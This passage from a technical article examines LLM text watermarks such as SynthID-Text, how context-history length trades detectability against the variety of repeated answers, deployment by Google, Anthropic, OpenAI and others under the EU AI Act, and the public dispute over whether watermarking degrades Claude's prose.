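The larger match moves more probability and leaves a stronger watermark, but it also shifts some of A's probability to B and C, which rise to 0.306 and 0.209. Dathathri and colleagues offer this as a "distortionary" configuration for cases where detection matters more than quality. Google uses the two-competitor version for Gemini.

### How long the sampler remembers

The tournament alone guarantees only that single tokens are unbiased. For longer text, Dathathri and colleagues add Hu and colleagues' context history, which they call repeated context masking. The sampler leaves a token unmarked if it has already used the current four-token context for marking in this response or the previous K − 1 responses, where K is an adjustable whole number.

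The guarantee covers K responses, and if K is infinite, the history is permanent. If K is at least 2, the history always covers two consecutive requests, which Hu and colleagues' batches don't always do.

The protection still ends after K responses. Suppose the coin service uses K = 10 and a user sends the same request repeatedly. The service returns its key on the first request, tosses a fair coin for the next nine, and returns the key again on the eleventh, because the key's first use has dropped out of the history. Answers 1, 11, 21 and so on are therefore always the same.

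The protection a given K provides also depends on whose responses count towards it. The published algorithm processes a single stream of prompts. If that stream contains every user's requests, a service that produces a million responses a day adds about 700 a minute, so K must exceed 700 to cover someone who repeats a question after one minute. Storing the contexts of 700 responses is easy, but a user can wait until the earlier response is no longer in the history.

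### Google's choice of one response

Google chose the guarantee for a single response (K = 1). Dathathri and colleagues explain that weaker guarantees can reduce the quality and diversity of text, while stronger ones can make the mark harder to detect and require more computing. They judge that K = 1 preserves quality and gives good detection, but concede "some reduction to inter-response diversity". With 30 rounds, the tournament itself increased the time per token on Gemma 7B by only 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds.

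They call this configuration "non-distortionary SynthID-Text" and report using it in Gemini. The name could mislead readers into expecting no distortion across several answers. The four-token context and 30 rounds are the settings for their experiments, so Gemini's values could differ.

The loss of variety follows from the variance argument, because with K = 1 each response is generated without regard to earlier ones. The size of the loss depends on the number of tournament rounds. If the first token has two equally likely options and the same prompt is sent twice, two unwatermarked answers start with the same token half the time. With one tournament round, they match 56% of the time, and with 30 rounds, at least 89% of the time. Under Aaronson's rule, they would always match. Once two answers diverge, their contexts differ, so their tokens are independent until both answers reach the same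 four tokens again.

Dathathri and colleagues compared the two methods with K = 1 for both. Both reduced the diversity of responses, but SynthID-Text reduced it less at the same level of detectability. This is partly because the tournament's candidates and tie-breaks come from ordinary random numbers, so the cipher makes some tokens more likely without fully determining the result.

The one-response guarantee also leaves the watermark open to discovery. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) set up their own model with SynthID-Text and K = 1, and found that repeated queries could reveal the watermark's presence. They expect a larger K to make this harder. They also tested Google's API for Gemini 1.5 and found no reliable evidence of a watermark, which is consistent with Google's statements at the time that only the Gemini app and website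 carried it.

### Twenty million Gemini responses

Before adopting the watermark, Google tested it on live Gemini traffic, sending a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Dathathri and colleagues compared how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher for the watermarked model and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

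Both rates are defined as shares of all the ratings received, so the two differences should be equal in size. The published differences are not quite equal, though both are tiny. The precision of the test depends on how many responses were rated. If all 20 million were, the margin of error for the difference would be at most about 0.04 percentage points. If one in a hundred were, it would be up to 0.4 points.

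The experiment is good evidence about single responses, because each thumbs-up rates one response, and an unbiased watermark should leave the average rating unchanged. That guarantee holds on average over keys, but the live service had to use particular keys, so the result also suggests that no unlucky key lowered the average rating across Gemini's many prompts.

The user-rating test provides hardly any evidence about K-shot stealthiness. Suppose a thousand people ask for a cat's name, and the watermarked model suggests the same name to most of them. Each person sees one name and has no reason to rate it lower than any other. A watermark could therefore make answers far more alike and still pass the test. Some users ask for a second answer, and a few may have voted against one that was too similar to the first, but the totals do not separate their votes from the rest.

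A smaller study has the same limitation, because raters saw only one watermarked and one unwatermarked answer to each question. They compared Gemma 7B's answers to 3,000 questions and found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. To test stealthiness, Google would have had to send each prompt several times to both the watermarked and unwatermarked models, then compare how similar each model's answers to the same prompt were.

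### The European duty to mark text

Since August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has also required providers of generative AI to mark their systems' audio, image, video and text output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial (current text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page). The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", within the limits of cost and current technology. Systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's material are exempt.

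According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the transparency duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute reprints as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), set the later date. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's guidelines exempt source code, very short strings, and output that passes only between machines.

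Article 50 does not limit how much a mark may change a model's output, in one response or across several. Its emphasis on effective and reliable marking gives providers a reason to prefer a short history, because with a permanent one, later copies of a popular answer would carry little or no mark.

A voluntary Code of Practice describes how providers can comply. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, providers following the code should include digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, and may add logging or fingerprinting. Logging alone would trivially satisfy K-shot stealthiness, because storing output and searching it for matches does not change how the model samples text. But the provider would have to store its responses to users, which Dathathri and colleagues consider a privacy problem, and the code includes logging only as an addition to the watermark.

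According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

### What Anthropic says about Claude

Anthropic disclosed its watermarking plans in a help article on 10 August 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) covered them the next day. On 14 August, Anthropic explained the method in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Claude's watermark is "a version of" SynthID-Text, and Anthropic applies it worldwide because the company has no lasting way to restrict it to Europe.

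Anthropic says the method has no practical impact on Claude's output. It reports that internal testing found no effect on content, creativity or readability, and it cites Google's live test and the study with human raters. It does not describe the internal tests, so it is unclear whether they assessed creativity in single answers or across the range of answers to one prompt. Only a test of the range would be relevant to K-shot stealthiness.

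The post does not discuss repeated queries. Its main analogy is a game of Monopoly in which the players replace the die with the digits of pi, read in order from a randomly chosen digit. The moves are as unpredictable to them as dice rolls, but someone who knows pi could later recognise the sequence.

The analogy works well for a single game but is too favourable for several, because each new game would start at a different random digit, much as each response in Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme starts at a random place in a list. Anthropic explains elsewhere in the post that Claude's watermark instead uses the key and the few preceding words. In a closer analogy, the players would use the last few moves to look up each roll in a secret table, so two games with the same recent moves would tend to continue in the same way.

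Anthropic also gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". It explains that the watermark does not make Claude always prefer "overcast" to "grey", because the choice depends on the preceding words. This is correct across different sentences, but if a user sends the same prompt twice and the preceding words are the same, a sampler with K = 1 would favour the same word both times.

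Anthropic has not published Claude's configuration. Neither the post nor its help page gives the context length, the number of rounds or competitors, the history span, or how often the key changes. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) notes in an illustration that the exact production settings are unpublished. "A version of" SynthID-Text could therefore mean Google's K = 1 or something stronger. A detectable watermark that keeps no record between requests cannot be exactly 2-shot stealthy, whatever its other settings. Anthropic has not said whether Claude's sampler keeps such a record.

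By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, including those customers use through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k setting. The detector is in private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organisations. Anthropic promises more detailed technical guidance, which might settle the question of the history.

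### OpenAI, Meta and Mistral

OpenAI had left Aaronson's prototype unused, but on 5 October 2026 it announced a text watermark in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Abu-Fadel (2026) gives the system's name as textGrain in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. It marks text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for eligible users in the EU, and developers elsewhere can switch it on. OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations and is giving researchers access to detection first.

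The detection figures support that caution. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, with a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. These figures don't show whether two answers to the same prompt are independent.

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) at Meta describe their watermark in *TextSeal*, a scientific paper rather than a product announcement. They call their two-key version of Aaronson's rule "distortion-free", but they define the term for a single token, which is a weaker guarantee than Google's. They left the context history out of their main tests because contexts of three or more tokens rarely repeat within a response.

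Sander and colleagues point out that the second key would let a sampler that keeps a history mark more tokens. The sampler could use one key the first time a context occurs and the other key the second time, and would have to leave the token unmarked only from the third occurrence on. In a history that covers many responses, this would double the number of tokens the provider can mark.

Mistral has been more open about repeated answers, since its figures for Keyrings let a customer see roughly how much variety the watermark costs.

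## How far do repeated answers shift, and does it matter?

The theorem in UWBench, the 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, predicts that a detectable watermark with a fixed key will drift from the model when a user repeats a prompt. To find out how far, they gave the marked model ten prompts, collected 1,000 responses to each under one key, and did the same with the unmarked model. As in the same group's test of the beta-watermark, the measure is the average size of the gap between the two mean scores for each prompt:

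$$\Delta=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big|\,\text{mean score}_i(\text{marked})-\text{mean score}_i(\text{unmarked})\,\big|.$$

The gap between two runs of the unmarked model again serves as the noise floor.

The table compares these gaps with the usual quality test, which uses one translation for each of 1,000 prompts. ITS-Edit and EXP-Edit are Kuditipudi and colleagues' schemes with a fixed secret list. ITS-Edit uses inverse transform sampling and EXP-Edit uses Aaronson's rule.

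| Scheme | Mean BLEU, one answer per prompt | BLEU gap, repeated prompts | Perplexity gap, repeated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked (second run for the gaps) | 20.17 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Red-green list, δ = 0.5 | 20.62 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Red-green list, δ = 2 | 17.94 | 2.00 | 1.94 |
| STA-1 | 20.56 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| MCmark, 20 segments | 20.10 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| DiPmark, α = 0.3 | 20.25 | 1.23 | 0.05 |
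| γ-reweight | 20.55 | 1.90 | 0.16 |
| EXP-Edit | 20.49 | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| SynthID-Text | 20.41 | 2.53 | 0.83 |
| ITS-Edit | 17.99 | 5.07 | 1.49 |

With one answer per prompt, γ-reweight and SynthID-Text score about as well as the unmarked model. On repeated prompts, they shift the translation score about four or five times as much as the mildly biased red-green list does.

### How an unbiased mark can move a prompt further than a biased one

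Suppose a translation depends on one choice of phrase. The model picks the better phrase 80% of the time, for a BLEU score of 30, and the worse one 20% of the time, for a score of 20. The mean score is 28.

Under γ-reweight, the better phrase gets a probability of 60% or 100%, depending on the key. The mean score for this prompt is therefore 26 or 30. Over many keys it averages 28, as guaranteed, but under any one key it is off by 2 points.

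Suppose a red-green list with δ = 0.5 makes one phrase green and the other red. The better phrase has a probability of 87% if it is green and 71% if it is red, so the mean score is 28.7 or 27.1. The average is 27.9, slightly too low because the rule is biased, but the typical gap is only 0.8 points.

Being unbiased limits a watermark's average shift over keys, while UWBench's gap depends on how strongly the rule shifts the output under the key in use. More responses reduce the sampling noise but do not change this shift. For a user, the shift depends on chance, because the same prompt might have gained as much as it lost with a different key.

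Unlike the others in the table, ITS-Edit also lost more than two points in the test with one answer per prompt. An unbiased scheme should not show such a loss on average over keys. Perhaps one unlucky secret list lowered the scores of many translations at once, or the software did not follow the published rule.

### How far to trust the gaps

With only ten prompts, the perplexity gaps for DiPmark, γ-reweight, STA-1 and the weak red-green list are largely chance. All four are below the noise floor, DiPmark's at about a quarter of it, yet a watermarked model should not be much closer to the original than a second run of the original is. The BLEU gaps are more convincing, at 4 to 42 times the floor.

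UWBench also includes a formal test with a guaranteed false positive rate. With 10,000 responses and scores of up to 100, its bound requires an excess of about 6.7 points over the noise floor for 95% confidence, and no scheme in the table reaches that. But the bound allows for scores that vary far more than those from repeated translations of one sentence, so the gaps could still be real.

In the earlier test of the beta-watermark, which used 1,000 prompts, the shift was also above the noise for γ-reweight and far above it for inverse transform sampling, so the order of these two does not depend on UWBench's ten prompts. The sizes of the shifts might depend on them, since the red-green list with δ = 2 moved BLEU about three times as far as γ-reweight in the earlier test, but the two moved it by nearly the same amount in UWBench.

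Wu and colleagues do not say whether the sampler kept its context history between responses. The gaps suggest that it did not, because with a shared history most tokens in the later answers to a prompt would come from the unmarked model, and the gap would shrink towards the noise floor. The results for γ-reweight and DiPmark therefore probably describe these schemes without the shared history that K-shot stealthiness requires.

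The benchmark's overall "unbiasedness" score gives 60% weight to the single-answer test and 40% to the repeated-prompt test. The red-green list with δ = 0.5, which is biased by definition, scores 0.988 and ranks above two provably unbiased schemes, γ-reweight (0.980) and SynthID-Text (0.965).

### What ten answers lose

The mean score can stay the same while the answers grow more alike, and people who sample repeatedly usually want variety. Guo and colleagues measured this loss of variety in November 2026 by requesting ten answers to each question. They first tested the default watermark in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. This watermark uses Aaronson's rule with one key. With Qwen2.5-7B, 99.9% of trivia questions produced ten identical short answers, compared with 36% without the watermark.

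This uniformity defeats a common way of improving accuracy, which is to sample several answers and take the most common one. The most common of ten answers was correct for 57.1% of the questions without the watermark and 54.7% with it, since ten copies of an answer are no better than one. The number of samples that agree normally indicates how far to trust the answer. Guo and colleagues checked how often a correct answer had more agreement than an incorrect one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The figure was 83% without the watermark and 50% with it.

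They then compared several watermarks across five open models. The table gives averages, with changes relative to unmarked text. The first column covers trivia questions with written-out reasoning, the next two cover all trivia formats, and the last also includes mathematics.

| Watermark | Requests with ten identical responses (%) | Change in agreement between answers (%) | Change in accuracy of the majority (points) | Change in chance that one of ten is right (points) |
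|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's rule, one key | 67.2 | +85.4 | −6.1 | −8.2 |
| SynthID-Text | 27.1 | +43.8 | −3.7 | −4.4 |
| Random choice among 16 keys | 0.9 | +4.8 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| History shared by the ten responses | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.1 |

SynthID-Text did less damage than Aaronson's rule with one key, but its effect was still large. The tested version clears its record of contexts after each response, which gives the guarantee Google chose for Gemini. Sharing that record across responses restored independence, as the theory predicts, but weakened detection in the same experiments.

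Watermarking affects long answers less than short ones. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems in a plain format, Aaronson's rule produced ten identical responses for only 8% of requests, and the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 92.8% to 90.7%. All five models tested have at most 14 billion parameters and ran at temperature 1, so the figures for a large commercial model could be quite different.

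A much smaller test suggests what a reader might notice. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, describes how the consultant Natzir Turrado ran SynthID-Text on an open model and asked it five times about a memorable trip to a coastal town. Four of the five answers opened almost identically, with a heart that sings or dances at the memory. Five answers under one key are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the larger measurements.

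Image generators show the same problem. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* reports results for watermarked images generated under a fixed key, with 60 images for each of 60 prompts. Gaussian Shading reduced variety among images from the same prompt by 9.1% and SEAL reduced it by 13.2%, while Tree-Ring left it unchanged. The loss therefore depends on the watermarking scheme as well as on reusing the key.

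### What outsiders can detect

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* showed in 2024 that someone without the key can tell whether a service uses a watermark from one of the three main families of the time: red-green lists, schemes with a fixed secret list, and schemes with a context history. Its tests use only the text of the responses, without the model's probabilities or control over the temperature.

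Repetition is the sign of a fixed-list scheme. With 1,000 responses and a list of 2,048 numbers, the median p-value was below 2 in a million on each of three models. For γ-reweight and DiPmark, the median ranged from 0.0002 to 0.02, and for δ-reweight it was below 1 in 10²⁶. Each type of test detected only its own family of watermarks. At the prices of the time, testing for a fixed list cost less than 30 cents and testing for a context history cost less than 10 cents.

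The result for γ-reweight, δ-reweight and DiPmark assumes that the provider clears the history from time to time. After each clearing, the sampler again marks contexts it had stopped marking, so an outsider can compare the marked and unmarked distributions without seeing the original model. A permanent history shared by all users would prevent this comparison, since the sampler would mark each context at most once. The paper treats such a history as unrealistic because it would leave the mark too weak.

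Temporary histories therefore preserve variety within their span but still reveal the watermark. The same paper describes Christ and colleagues' undetectable scheme as a promising solution that is not yet practical. It also reports on a variant of Aaronson's rule that, like their scheme, starts the watermark only after enough unpredictable text. The variant's watermark was harder to discover but weaker.

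### Is a single answer enough?

Those who think 1-shot stealthiness suffices argue that most people ask a chatbot a question, read the answer and move on. The guarantee covers that answer completely, since the watermark doesn't change the average grade it would get, however a reader grades it. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, describes a model's output as one sample from a vast cloud of possible texts, nearly all about equally good, so a watermark can influence which one is chosen without any loss that an ordinary user would notice.

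They can also point out that any stronger requirement makes the watermark harder to detect. If a watermark is meant to let teachers, editors or regulators recognise machine-written text, weakening it to protect a property that few users rely on may not be worthwhile.

The opposing view is that repeated sampling is ordinary use. Keyvan imagines a writer who dislikes a suggested sentence, presses retry, and gets one too similar to the first. The supplement to Google's own paper, as Keyvan quotes it, concedes that the lack of variety could hurt "a system which generates many responses then selects the best one". Researchers who estimate a model's uncertainty from the spread of its answers depend on that spread even more directly. A developer who sends one prompt many times to collect training data would also get fewer distinct examples than the sample size suggests.

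Repetition can also mislead the provider. Phan and colleagues discuss a company that pools weak evidence from many texts to show that a rival has copied its model. Pooling works only if the samples are sufficiently independent and the detector accounts for repeated prompts and duplicated text.

The last argument for K-shot stealthiness is security, because an attacker can learn a deviation that stays the same from one request to the next. Jiang and colleagues found that StealthInk was much harder to forge than a biased watermark, although forgeries still passed more often than they would by chance.

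These arguments require histories of different lengths. A researcher who requests ten answers together needs independence only within that request, so a record that lasts for the request is enough. The writer who presses the retry button needs the record to carry over between his or her own requests, but not to cover anybody else's. Only the defence against attackers with many accounts requires a record shared by all users. A provider could therefore repair most of the loss of variety without a permanent global history, but its defence against forgery would still be incomplete.

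### The dispute over Claude's prose

In August 2026, days after Anthropic disclosed its plans to watermark Claude's text, the technology writer John Gruber attacked them in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). He argued that no two synonyms mean quite the same thing and that a tool should choose the best word every time. Because a watermark sometimes makes a worse word more likely and the best one less likely, he concluded that "by definition it must make text worse".

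Gruber thought the method used a red-green list. A commenter on Aaronson's post traced this to an article Gruber had recommended, which demonstrates a biased scheme of that kind. The commenter granted that Gruber's concern would have some basis with such a scheme.

SynthID-Text also favours some tokens over others in each round of its tournament, so Gruber's picture is roughly right for any one sentence. In *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, Goedecke supposes that Claude chooses "overcast" 80% of the time and "grey" 20%. One round raises the probability of "overcast" to 96% in a quarter of cases, lowers it to 64% in another quarter, and otherwise leaves it at 80%. The best word does sometimes become less likely, as Gruber says, but his argument omits the equal gains in other cases, which keep the average at 80%. The 1-shot guarantee is therefore enough for a provider to refute the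 claim that the average answer gets worse.

Goedecke concludes that a user will get "grey" 20% of the time with or without the watermark. This is correct on average over keys, and requires only an unbiased rule for single tokens. It should also be approximately true under one key across many different sentences. But it is false for a user who resends the same sentence to a service that keeps no record between requests. With 30 tournament rounds, two answers would contain the same word at least 90% of the time, compared with 68% for the unmarked model. The service would have to be K-shot stealthy over those retries for "grey" to appear in about 20% of them under any key.

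Gruber's friend Daniel Jalkut defended watermarking in Bitsplitting's *AI Can't Adulterate its Own Writing*. He argued that because every candidate token is acceptable to the model, favoring one over another is as likely to improve the text as to harm it. This is true of an unbiased rule but not of biased rules in general, as the red-green list's lower scores show. Jalkut also compared watermarking to reversing the digits of a random number, which leaves it just as random. The comparison works for a number that the sampler uses once, but not for repeated answers, where the sampler uses the same number again.

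Gruber's reply in Daring Fireball, *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), accepts that models choose words at random and that this improves their prose. He objects that a watermark's randomness serves a different purpose and so probably makes the text at least slightly worse. But the purpose of a random number doesn't affect the text. If each answer is as probable as before, the expected grade is also the same, whoever does the grading. Gruber also asked for examples that prove the point, but one pair of texts cannot settle it, because either could be better by luck. A fair test would need many pairs and several keys.

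Gruber also drew support from Anthropic's remark that code carries less of a watermark because it often has to be exact. He took this as an admission that the mark harms precision, which good prose needs too. But code carries less of a mark because it tends to have less entropy, which leaves less room for one. Anthropic may have encouraged the misreading by explaining that the watermark "isn't applied" where only one answer is right, as if the software made an exception for such cases.

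Gruber was largely right about one piece of evidence, Google's ratings. Nobody gives an answer a thumbs-down because it names bananas instead of pineapple, so the ratings are poor at detecting fine differences in wording. The argument that quality is unchanged rests mainly on the proof, with the ratings as a check that nothing went badly wrong in practice.

In the comments under his own post, Aaronson wrote scathingly that Gruber did not understand that users cannot detect the difference between pseudorandom and truly random choices. This is a much stronger claim than that average quality is unchanged. If it covers users who may ask as often as they like, it requires undetectability as Christ and colleagues define it, and Aaronson's post credits them, not his own scheme, with achieving that. Anyone who sends a trivia question ten times to a service that runs his 2022 rule with one key may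 well notice the difference.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose defence of the watermark was recommended by Aaronson, made a similar claim. He wrote that people cannot tell marked text from unmarked text "at all" and that the model keeps "the same effective distribution". The 1-shot guarantee supports this for someone reading one answer, but not for someone comparing several answers to the same prompt.

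Keyvan sided with Gruber for this reason. He argued that if the companies had only swapped one set of random numbers for another, repeated answers would not become more alike. The companies did only swap the numbers, but the new numbers repeat whenever the context does. Keyvan is still right that repeated answers become less varied, and this is a better objection than Gruber's because no 1-shot guarantee can rule out this loss of variety.

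Part of the quarrel was about writing itself. On Six Colors, Dan Moren said that a language model doesn't write at all, so there was no writing to pervert. 404 Media took Gruber's side and quoted the journalism scholar Jeff Jarvis, who accused Anthropic of treating words as interchangeable. Jarvis was objecting to an attitude, which a proof about probabilities doesn't address.

### Concealment after disclosure

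In his follow-up, Gruber also rejects watermarks that a company applies without telling its users and that only the company can check, even if the prose does not suffer "one iota". Mowshowitz quotes a customer who similarly will not accept changes to a model's output that do not serve her needs, even harmless ones. He replies that every model already results from countless decisions that its customers did not ask for. A stealthiness guarantee cannot settle this disagreement, because it limits what a watermark does to the text, while the customer's complaint is about who decides whether to change the output.

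Anthropic and Google have both announced their text watermarks, but stealthiness still has a purpose after disclosure. Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows about the watermark and how the scheme works, and lacks only the secret key. On this view, stealthiness hides the pattern that a particular key produces, which a forger would need to imitate. Disclosure does not affect how varied the answers are.

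The shift does matter for consent. Hu and colleagues worried that a provider could apply an undetectable watermark without its users' knowledge or agreement. A public announcement addresses that worry only for companies that make one. For other companies, outsiders have to rely on testing the models' answers, and a stealthier watermark makes those tests less informative. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro in 2024 and found no sign of a watermark. If any of them had carried a K-shot stealthy watermark, with K large enough to cover all the queries, the tests would have been no more likely to report a watermark than if there were none.
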